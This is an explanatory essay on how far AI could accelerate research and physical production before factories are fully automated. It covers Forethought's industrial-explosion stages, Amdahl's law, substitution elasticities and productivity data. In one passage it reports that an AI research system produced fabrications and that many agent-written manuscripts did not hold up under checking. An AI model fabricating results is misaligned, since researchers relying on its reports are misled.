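# How far AI can accelerate R&D and production before factories are fully automated

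## What does it mean to speed up research and production before factories run themselves?

AI may become able to do most desk work years before machines can do most manual work. During those years, AI systems could plan experiments, design products and run supply chains, while people and existing robots continued to carry, assemble, repair and build things. Researchers disagree widely about how much this could speed up science, industry and arms production. Some expect a modest gain, while others expect output to reach about ten times its present level within a few years.

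A cleanroom at Harvard University, a dust-free workshop for making microscopic devices, has a small working version of this arrangement, in which AI agents advise a person who does all the handling. Newcomers usually need months or years of mentoring to master cleanroom work. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave newcomers mixed-reality goggles, which lay text and graphics over the wearer's view of the room. The goggles stream video to APEX, a set of four AI agents. The first writes out the procedure, the second lists the tools, materials and actions visible in each video frame, and the third works out which step the user has reached. The fourth compares the user's actions with the procedure and sends advice to the goggles.

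One task was spin-coating, which spreads a thin liquid film over a spinning wafer. Novices with only the operating manual produced films that were broken or far from the right thickness, while novices wearing the goggles hit the target range on their first attempt. On an etching machine, a user entered 100 watts for 10 seconds where the procedure required 50 watts for 30 seconds, and an alert with the correct values appeared in time to correct the mistake. Across four kinds of operator error on that machine, the system's average accuracy was 96%. Lin and colleagues chose human operators because they judged that current robots cannot do long, dexterous, safety-critical work of this sort. Experts also supplied much of the know-how. They curated the library of procedures, and the guidance draws on recordings of experts at work.

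Factories also use simpler forms of AI assistance. Automation World's *Dr. Pepper and the Chocolate Giant* reports that the Hershey Company uses AI agents from the software firm Augmentir to schedule maintenance and production line starts and stops, and gives workers step-by-step digital instructions for their tasks. The account relies heavily on Augmentir's chief marketing officer, so it is better evidence that companies use such tools than that the tools raise output.

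### Terms

"Automation" covers everything from a barcode check to a factory with nobody in it, so the distinctions need some care.

- *Cognitive labour* is work that a person could do remotely at a computer: planning, design, analysis, coordination.
- *Physical labour* needs a body or a machine on the spot. Assembly, construction, repair and the handling of samples all count.
- *AI-directed labour* is physical labour that people or existing robots do while AI decides what they do, how, and in what order.
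- *Full automation* means production that needs no human labour, including the building and repair of the machines themselves. A dark, unstaffed factory does not qualify if its robots come from a plant full of human workers.
- *R&D speed-up* is the number of years of progress, at the pace before AI, that researchers achieve in one calendar year. A speed-up of five packs five years of progress into one.
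- *Doubling time* is the time in which a quantity, such as output or the number of robots, doubles.

### Three stages of industrial growth

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They ask how physical production would develop once AI can do human cognitive labour. They define an *industrial explosion* as accelerating growth in physical production, driven by automated factories that build more and better automated factories. They expect it to pass through three stages.

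The first stage is AI-directed human labour. Workers wear sensors, perhaps just a phone with a camera and microphone, and AI advises each one in real time. AI can also use the same data to improve how whole factories run and to coordinate many people on a complicated project, updating plans as the work goes on. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate a total gain of about tenfold, after which the physical limits of human workers constrain production.

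Autonomous robot factories come next. The change would be gradual, with people keeping the tasks at which they still have a strong advantage over machines, until robots surpass the best manual workers at everything. At that point the robots can collectively reproduce. Their factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they can build another set of factories like themselves.

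The last stage is nanotechnology, or manufacturing with very small machines. The argument for it is that small things are quicker to build. Bacteria multiply faster than large animals, and a small object has more surface for its volume, so it can take in material faster. Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss this stage as "atomically precise manufacturing" in Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* It is by far the most speculative stage, and it matters least for the years before full automation, when AI directs human labour and robots then take over one task after another.

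### Why thinking work comes first

The order of the stages depends on AI automating cognitive labour before physical labour. Forethought gives three reasons to expect this. Cognitive tasks are less varied, especially in key fields such as AI research. They produce far more data, in documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings, whereas data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. They also happen entirely on computers, which avoids the difficulties of handling physical objects.

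The point about variety is the weakest, at least for cognitive labour in general. AI research may be a fairly narrow set of tasks, but running a shipyard or a hospital involves a wide range of cognitive tasks. The point about data is stronger today, but AI-directed labour might weaken it. Lin and colleagues already match video of expert technicians, with optional hand and gaze tracking, to each step of a procedure. Thousands of workers in similar goggles would generate a large record of how people do physical work. It is unclear how well a robot with different hands could learn from that record.

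AI also improves faster than robot technology. Forethought estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, compared with one to four years for robot technology. A developer who has trained a capable AI system can also run millions of copies straight away, whereas building a million humanoid robots would take years, even after the design was perfected.

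### Why AI-directed labour needs no new robots

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early account of the idea in a June 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He imagined a worker with no training in the job wearing a smartphone on a headset. The AI would see and hear through the phone and coach the worker's movements more skillfully than any human instructor.

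Shulman argued that even in an advanced plant, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change, and only a limited part moving their hands. If AI takes over the looking and deciding, the same workers can do more manual work. Office workers whose cognitive labour has lost its value can take up manual work too. Shulman supposed, for the sake of argument, that hand motions make up about 10% of all work, which would leave room for a rich country to expand its manual labour roughly tenfold.

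Shulman argued that AI would use human workers, even though it could run machines directly, because robots were scarce. Industry made only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and hands were among their most expensive parts. Billions of people already exist, and he pointed to their "enormous number of underutilized hands and feet". He compared people with computer chips. Better software improves every chip already installed, whereas a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. Good instructions are like software because they raise the value of the existing workforce.

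The comparison somewhat overstates how readily people change. Chips can be updated at once, but workers have to learn and may refuse, and Forethought itself says that human adaptability and regulation would set the pace in practice. Equipment is also a limit. APEX can read a machine's state only when the user looks at it, which can interrupt the work, so Lin and colleagues suggest connecting the cleanroom's instruments to a network that the system can read directly. AI-directed labour can therefore begin without new robots, but a factory would still have to buy sensors, rewire old machines and persuade its staff to cooperate.

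Shulman expected human workers to build the early waves of robots, partly in converted car plants. Their manual labor would stop mattering once robots approached the human population in number. Davidson and Hadshar treat the same period as a stage with its own measurable gain. Shulman said in the interview that an earlier report by Davidson, on how quickly AI progress could accelerate, had grown out of Shulman's work and that he had advised on it. Their shared estimate of gains of up to about tenfold is therefore closer to one line of thought than to two independent findings.

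### Output, growth and invention

Claims that AI will "speed up the economy" can refer to three quantities, each of which can change without the others. The *level of output* is how much an economy produces in a year. The *growth rate* is how fast that level rises. The *pace of invention*, which the R&D speed-up measures, is how fast new designs and methods arrive.

Two imaginary countries both start with an output of 100. In the first, directing workers with AI raises output tenfold over five years, and growth then settles at 2% a year because the workers are already performing as well as they can. In the second, factories reproduce themselves and output doubles every two years.

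| Year | One-time tenfold gain, then 2% growth | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 566 |
| 10 | 1,104 | 3,200 |
| 15 | 1,219 | 18,102 |

For five years, the country with the one-time gain appears to be the one with explosive growth, averaging 58% a year. But a tenfold rise is only a little over three doublings, and nothing in the process then produces another. By year fifteen, the country with self-reproducing factories makes about fifteen times as much. This is why Forethought measures the stage of AI-directed human labour by the size of its productivity gain, and the stage of autonomous factories by a doubling time. A tenfold rise in output would still be enormous, even though it isn't sustained explosive growth, and a five-year lead might decide a war or an arms race.

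In an industrial explosion, growth keeps getting faster, so steady doubling does not qualify. In Forethought's model, which ignores resource limits, the number of robots grows at a constant exponential rate while robot technology stays the same. If inventors make robots twice as easy to build, the growth rate doubles. An industrial explosion therefore needs both factories that can reproduce and a stream of inventions to improve them.

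R&D can also speed up with little effect on output. If R&D ran five times faster for two years, it would produce ten years' worth of new designs, but output would barely change until somebody built the plants to use them. Output can also rise without any invention, for example when clerks move to factory work.

### What AI could do by late 2026

The three-stage scheme assumes AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. This is a common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI of late 2026 fell short of it, by a margin that depended heavily on the task.

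AI did best on engineering with a clear goal. According to OpenAI's internal measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI's researchers also spent far more on agents, with the median researcher using $2,400 worth a day in October. This spending is a measure of effort, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more research activity does not by itself establish faster scientific progress, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot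 of time to correct.

AI agents did worse at original research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

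A team that included Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University found a similar pattern with a different method, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a Nature Portfolio article. The team gave an AI system the research questions behind two papers the system had not seen, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The system ran hundreds of experiments and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on hypotheses too early, did not change course when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing unused. The authors gave it two out of six on one question and one out of six on the other.

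Using more agents did not remove these weaknesses. In a twelve-week trial on the research platform alphaXiv, 35 laboratories used AI agents to study computational questions and produced 936 manuscripts. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that the main conclusion did not hold up in 77 of the 156 cases where checkers followed up important criticisms by rerunning code and examining data. Those cases had already drawn serious objections, so the error rate across all the manuscripts may be lower. Graders who did not know which papers came from AI rated the AI work higher on experimental design and caution, and the human work higher on novelty and significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) likewise describes the research as rigorous but in need of human guidance.

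These results will date quickly, since OpenAI's success rates about doubled in seven months. They also come from the most favourable setting, where an AI system can run the whole experiment on a computer. The alphaXiv trial included no physical experiments. Researchers who do run them use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the lab, according to a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

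## How much can faster thinking speed up work that also needs hands, machines and time?

### One project with steps in sequence

Suppose an engineering team spends 70 days of a 100-day project on design, analysis and paperwork, and the other 30 days building and testing a prototype. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, that part shrinks to 7 days. The prototype still takes 30, so the team finishes in 37 days, 2.7 times as fast. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would last 30 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 100 divided by 30, or about 3.3.

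Computer scientists know this calculation as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program. If a share *s* of the time stays as it was and everything else goes *k* times faster, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

With infinitely fast thinking, the speed-up reaches its limit of 1/*s*.

| Physical share of the time | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
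|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

When physical work takes up a large share of a project's time, the first tenfold speedup in thinking brings most of the gain. If that share is 30%, thinking ten times faster makes the whole project 2.7 times as fast, and thinking a hundred times faster makes it only about 3.3 times as fast.

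The law is about *serial time*, the time taken by steps that must each wait for the result of the one before. It also assumes that the physical work takes as long as before, which is doubtful for research. A better-designed prototype might pass its tests at the first attempt instead of the third. If good planning cut the 30 days of building and testing to 15, the limit would double to 6.7. People who accept the formula can still disagree about a research programme because they expect good planning to save different numbers of experiments. The physical share also differs between fields. A mathematician may have no experiments to wait for, while a drug developer waits years for trials.

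### An economy with two inputs

A whole economy has more room to adapt than a single project. A builder with plenty of engineers can calculate stresses more carefully and use less steel, and a factory with constant monitoring can get more out of an old machine. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another in this way. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input is a *bottleneck* that caps output however plentiful the other becomes.

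Economists usually put this into a production function with constant elasticity. With equal weights on cognitive input *C* and physical input *P*, output *Y* is

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Both inputs start at 1, so output starts at 1 too. Now AI raises cognitive input to 10 while physical input stays at 1.

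- At σ = 0.5, both small exponents equal −1. Output is 1 ÷ (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8.
- At σ = 1, the formula would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1 it turns into the square root of *C* times *P*. The square root of 10 is about 3.2.
- At σ = 2, the small exponents equal ½. Output is (0.5 × 3.16 + 0.5 × 1)², or about 4.3.

Larger increases in thinking pull these cases much further apart.

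| Elasticity | Cognitive input × 10 | Cognitive input × 100 | Unlimited cognitive input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

With ten times as much cognitive labour, output is about 2.4 times as high at σ = 2 as at σ = 0.5. With a hundred times as much, it is 15 times as high. This explains a good deal of the disagreement about AI and growth, since the value of σ matters far more to someone who expects an enormous increase in cognitive labour than to someone who expects a modest one.

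The row for σ = 0.5 also matches the row for a 50% physical share under Amdahl's law, because the two formulas are identical at that elasticity. A modeller who picks 0.5 is therefore treating the economy rather like one project with fixed physical steps. With σ still at 0.5, a physical weight of 80% instead of 50% would lower the ceiling from 2 to 1.25, and a weight of 20% would raise it to 5.

### Where the elasticities come from

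Economic models of AI often take this number from research on a related question. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic's research institute, set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5. They base the value on an estimate across three broad groups of occupations and acknowledge that other estimates fall both below and above 1. The economists Jones and Tonetti use a value well below 1 in a model where machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Growth accelerates in their model, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks that people still do limit total output even after machines have taken over most of the others.

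In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate an elasticity within research, namely how easily AI companies can substitute between researchers and the computing power (compute) they use for experiments. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should shift strongly towards compute, and the size of the shift gives the elasticity. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

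The estimate was 2.58, which would mean that extra thinking can readily make up for scarce compute. But researchers may need experiments on something close to the size of the latest models, and these needed more compute as models grew. When Whitfill and Wu used the same 27 observations but counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

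The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This weakens the second estimate most, because it makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. The first estimate is also uncertain, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but their theory has different implications for values above and below 1. The lower estimate is only about one standard error below 1.

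Neither number should go straight into a forecast for chemistry or engineering. An AI company can rent more compute within days, and an AI agent can start a computational experiment by itself, but a team that needs a wind tunnel, a cleanroom or a group of patients can't get these on demand. The reason the two estimates differ is more useful outside AI than the estimates themselves. Careful thinking can replace many expensive tests only where a scale model or a simulation reliably predicts how the full-sized thing will behave.

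### Moving people to the tasks that remain

The calculations so far hold physical input fixed, but people who are no longer needed at desks can move to other work. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, therefore argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a few tasks that are hard to automate would not hold growth back for long. If people must still do one task in 20, Binder writes, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

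Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks, five to each. If machines take over 19 of the tasks and all 100 people move to the last one, that task has 20 times its old workforce and can support 20 times the output. Binder adds that by the time production had grown that much, engineers would probably have found a way to automate the last task too.

The arithmetic is sound, but it requires the machines doing the other 19 tasks to multiply 20-fold too, along with materials, energy and floor space. It also requires robots to be doing nearly all the manual work already, so that people are left with only one task in 20. Soon after AI takes over cognitive labour, the human share would be far larger. Around 60% of workers could work from home at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to a survey that Kording and Marinescu (2025) cite in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the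 Future of Work*. If AI did all of that work and everyone moved to the remaining 40%, the same reasoning would allow output to grow 2.5-fold. Any further growth would have to come from higher output per manual worker.

Reallocating workers also raises output in the two-input example. Suppose the half of the workforce that did cognitive work moves to physical work, with enough equipment for everyone, so that physical input doubles from 1 to 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the cognitive input gives an output of 3.3 instead of 1.8, and the ceiling on output rises from 2 to 4.

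However, cognitive workers cannot all move into physical work at once. Korinek and colleagues point out that a software engineer may find it difficult to become an electrician. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, yet nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They attach no probability to this scenario, but it shows that an economy can be short of physical workers while other workers are unemployed.

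Binder's argument is about how much can be produced, not how long any single result takes. A carmaker that still needs people to fit seats can build 20 times as many cars with 20 times as many fitters. Suppose it also has to run a new battery through 1,000 hours of charging before settling the design. Twenty times as many technicians could test 20 batteries side by side, but the first result would still take 1,000 hours. If the next design depends on that result, the extra technicians have nothing to do in the meantime.

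The two cases are easy to confuse because both limits have the form 1/*s*. In Binder's argument, *s* is the share of labour that people must still supply, which companies can meet by hiring more people. In Amdahl's law, *s* is a share of elapsed time, and hiring does not provide more time. A country could therefore build many times as many engines of existing designs while developing the next engine only three times as fast.

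### How many researchers can usefully work at once?

Running tests in parallel helps when no test depends on another's result. AI could enormously expand the supply of researchers, so it matters a great deal how much research can be divided this way.

A common formula for research makes the growth rate of technology proportional to

$$S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here *S* is the number of researchers and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent β sets how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances, and λ sets how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, a team needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this formula to estimate what a fast-growing population of AI researchers could achieve in the decade after AI's research effort matches that of humans. It estimates that total factor productivity, the output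 an economy gets from given inputs, would rise about 50-fold. That is more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace in ten years, an R&D speed-up of over 30 times.

In a formula of this kind, each doubling of researchers raises the pace by the same proportion, however many there already are, so the pace has no maximum. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a factory whose owners want to make robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

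Trammell therefore assumes that useful research effort equals the research inputs available only up to a ceiling, which is the capacity to divide up the work, run the parts at the same time and recombine the results. He calls the means of doing this *parallelization technology*. An accurate simulator of the factory's production line would count, since engineers could try many changes on it at once. So would software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

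What happens after AI automates research then depends on how fast this capacity improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the ceiling never matters and the usual models hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates explosively, but the explosion takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

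Trammell applies the model mainly to research on AI itself, where he sees two causes of the limit. The first is that experiments have serial depth. A training run is partly a chain of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. More chips allow more runs at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten a run. The second is that researchers must coordinate so that a million of them do not pursue the same few ideas.

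AI could make coordination much easier. New copies start with the same knowledge and can read one another's logs without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots, at least for now. Trammell objects that hardly anyone has measured the limit on useful group size, though he does not claim that it will prevent or even delay an explosion. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and recording when extra agents stop helping.

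Trammell's ceiling can rise, unlike the fixed limit in Amdahl's law. Each improvement in tools lets more researchers work at once, and better robots might eventually let engineers rebuild a factory very quickly. In physical research, though, raising the ceiling often requires more test rigs and faster instruments, not just software coordination, and somebody has to build that equipment first.

Tasks that AI cannot do impose a related limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of AI progress. Greater efficiency lets the same hardware do more automated research, while greater capability lets AI take over tasks that only people could do. If the share of human-only tasks shrinks too slowly, those tasks make up a growing share of the effective cost of research, and growth slows however efficient AI becomes. Greater capability alone is not enough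 either, because a fixed population of AI researchers cannot sustain exponential growth.

Korinek and colleagues reach the most pessimistic result for research. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, which they attribute partly to physical tasks that hold research back. But they also assume that society spends the same share of its income on research with or without AI. Research input can therefore rise only as much as the economy does, which almost guarantees a small effect. They call their estimate a likely lower bound, since the model leaves out several ways in which research and automation could reinforce each other.

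### Does intelligence saturate?

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, both at the University of Pennsylvania, have modelled how physical work limits the output AI can add across the whole economy. Their model has an intelligence sector, which covers cognitive work, and a physical sector. Each sector combines labour with its own kind of capital, and a constant-elasticity function combines their outputs. The elasticity of substitution between the sectors is below 1, so if physical input is fixed, each addition of AI raises output by less than the last until output stops rising. They call this *intelligence saturation*.

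In the popular article *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Körding and Marinescu write that however clever a baseball batter's brain became, some balls would still be out of reach and others too fast. They apply the same reasoning to construction, where manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical work, which Kording and Marinescu did not measure. They used an existing estimate for capital and labour in manufacturing. But factory labour includes both physical work and much of the thinking, so that estimate is for a different pair of inputs.

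Their historical evidence is only suggestive. They point out that information technology added no more than one percentage point to annual growth at its peak, and that research productivity has fallen even as researchers gained better computers. Saturation would explain both facts, but so would a simpler account in which the computers of the 1990s could do only a small part of cognitive work and good ideas were getting harder to find anyway.

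A reader's comment under the article raised the most important objection, that intelligence can design robots and the factories that make them. Binder argues in detail that an AI that can do every remote job, including work that demands spatial reasoning and real-time control, should be able to operate a machine. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they lacked sight and judgement. That is why human operators could do skilled work through remote manipulators long before robots could do it alone. Binder also expects robots to pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would do so in six weeks.

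Kording and Marinescu expect robots to improve slowly. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing, while the price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months. This difference matters less if Binder's figure of six weeks is even roughly right, because companies would then want robots at today's prices. The constraint would be how many robots and factories the world could build each year.

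In the two-input example, an elasticity of 0.5 put the ceiling on output at twice the physical input. If robots double the physical input, the ceiling doubles too. Output can therefore keep growing over a decade even if, at every moment, adding cognitive labour alone would soon stop raising it much. The pace of that growth depends on how fast people and machines can add physical capacity.

### A measured case from software

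Software development needs almost no physical labour, so faster thinking should turn into faster output more easily there than in other work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, so that few people in the comparison group would be using AI undetected.

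The researchers measured output at successive stages of software development. Developers write lines of code in files and save related changes as a *commit*. They then ask colleagues to accept the changes through a *pull request*. Accepted changes go into the project, and a finished version goes out as a *release*. After developers had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, activity at each stage had risen to the following multiples of its level before adoption.

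| Stage | Activity compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. With each generation of tools, releases increased much less than the amount of code written. Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

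Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of production functions like the one above. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with effort such as reviewing code or deciding what to ship. Their results fit an elasticity of 0.25, lower than the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues assume for the whole economy. In such a chain, a tool that helps near the end can raise final output more than a much stronger tool at the start, because its gain passes through fewer bottlenecks.

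The study is observational, and developers who adopt AI may differ from others in ways that matching does not account for. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing their method on coding tools without AI and by checking that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. They also count a small update and a major new product equally as releases, so developers who put more into each release would look less productive than they were. They warn that the figures may not apply to other fields.

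The bottlenecks in this study are mostly human review and judgement, which are cognitive labour. An AI that could check code as reliably as it writes it would remove many of them, but it would not make a battery test finish sooner. The elasticity of 0.25 is therefore weak evidence of how well thinking can replace hands and machines. The study does show that a large gain in one kind of thinking can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products, even when little physical work is involved.

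Some of the gain was also lost after release. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces and found that releases of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, accelerating sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have had time to find them; the data don't show which.

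## How much more could human workers produce under AI direction?

After the roughly 2.5-fold gain from moving office workers into manual jobs, output can rise further only if each manual worker produces more. AI direction could achieve this in several ways, some of which don't require anyone to work faster by hand.

Live guidance saves the time workers spend looking up the next step, waiting for a supervisor or redoing a faulty part. It could also shorten training, which matters most for former office workers who have never used the tools.

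The recordings that make guidance possible also let AI improve the process. If most workers take six minutes to fit a seal and one takes four, software could compare the recordings, find what the faster worker does differently and teach it to the others. AI could also coordinate many sites as conditions change. If a truck carrying valves breaks down, AI could immediately move the fitters waiting for those valves to another job, instead of leaving them idle until a manager reschedules their work.

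### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar reach their figure of about ten by multiplying three gains.

| Source of the gain | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | The very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times | Top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
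| More manual workers | about 2 times | Office workers change jobs |

The product is 12, and Davidson and Hadshar give the overall figure as about 10. They also point out that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, but this is weak evidence because pay varies with region and type of job as well as how much a person gets done.

Davidson and Hadshar defined the "best" worker as someone whose output is three standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average, and on a bell curve about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of it. For the best firms they used only two standard deviations, because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but not its equipment.

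In the online discussion of the note, Forethought said this one-time gain would arrive over several years. It did not rule out that AI could eventually find ways of organising companies that raise output more than a hundredfold, but gave no evidence for this.

### How much better are the best workers?

On a bell curve, about one worker in 740 is at least three standard deviations above the average. The estimate of a twofold gain therefore depends on AI raising ordinary workers to a level that very few reach.

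The spread in output between workers also depends on the job. In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) found that the standard deviation of output, as a percentage of average output, was larger in jobs that require people to process more information. The last two columns below are calculated from their percentages, assuming output follows a bell curve.

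| Complexity of the job | Standard deviation | Worker one standard deviation above average | Worker three above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 1.2 times average | 1.6 times |
| Medium | 32% | 1.3 times | 2.0 times |
| High | 48% | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |

If AI lifted the average worker by one standard deviation, to a level that only one in six workers reaches today, output per worker would rise by 20 to 50%. The gains would be larger in complex jobs, which fits the idea that AI can supply the thinking, and smaller in the simplest manual work. Hunter and colleagues adjusted their figures upwards because employers have already turned away some weak applicants, so the spread in output among people now in these jobs is probably narrower than those figures.

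*It does not matter how hard you work* (Sheveleva, Jones and Harris, 2023) uses electronic records from a large retailer's British warehouse, where staff move goods from deliveries into storage. The records cover 2.6 million transactions by 540 workers over 230 days, and give the product, the number of units and the time in seconds for each transaction. On products of average difficulty, workers at the 90th percentile were 1.9 times as fast as workers at the 10th. Raising average workers to the 90th percentile would therefore make them about 1.4 times as fast.

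Differences between products explained more than half of the variation in speed, while lasting differences between workers explained only 12%. An average worker was 4.6 times as productive with easy products as with difficult ones. Teaching everyone to move like the fastest worker would therefore not address the main cause of slow work. AI might raise output more by using the same records to find the awkward products and getting suppliers to pack them differently. It could also match people to products, since Sheveleva and colleagues found signs that some workers are relatively better at some tasks.

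The policy researcher David Manheim objected to Forethought's assumption that worker productivity follows a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, copying them would much more than double output. In a footnote to a separate estimate about robots, Forethought cites a study in which workers three standard deviations above average were worth 25 times as much in dollars as the median worker. The warehouse does not fit this pattern, because although its transaction speeds had a long tail of very high values, the products caused most of that tail and the workers very little. But unpacking goods is simple work, and Manheim could still be right about jobs such as finding faults in complicated machinery.

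Differences between workers show how much room there is for improvement, but finding out whether instruction can close the gap requires comparing guided workers with unguided ones. The cleanroom results are encouraging, though Lin and colleagues tested accuracy, not output over a working week. A randomised trial with novices in a biology laboratory is a stricter test of AI advice, but the setting is unlike a factory. Many of the figures from industry are company claims. Boeing reported in the 2010s that trainees who assembled a practice wing section with augmented reality took about a third less time than trainees with drawings, making them about 1.5 times as fast. The instructions came from people, not a modern AI system, so better guidance might achieve more. But experienced fitters have less to gain than trainees, because they already know the next step.

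### How much better are the best-run plants?

Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, compared plants within narrow American manufacturing industries, such as saw blade manufacturing. The plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically gets almost twice as much output from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, a plant two standard deviations above average would be about 1.7 times as productive as an average one, which is the bottom of Forethought's range.

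Output per worker varies more, by about four to one between the same percentiles, so the same calculation gives a gain of about 3. But a plant can have high output per worker because it owns better machines, which AI advice can't supply. In the United States, a factor of 3 therefore appears to require some of the best plants' equipment as well as their organisation. Gaps in output from the same inputs are wider elsewhere. In eight Danish industries, firms at the 90th percentile produced on average 3.3 times as much from the same inputs as firms at the 10th, which would imply a gain of about 2.5.

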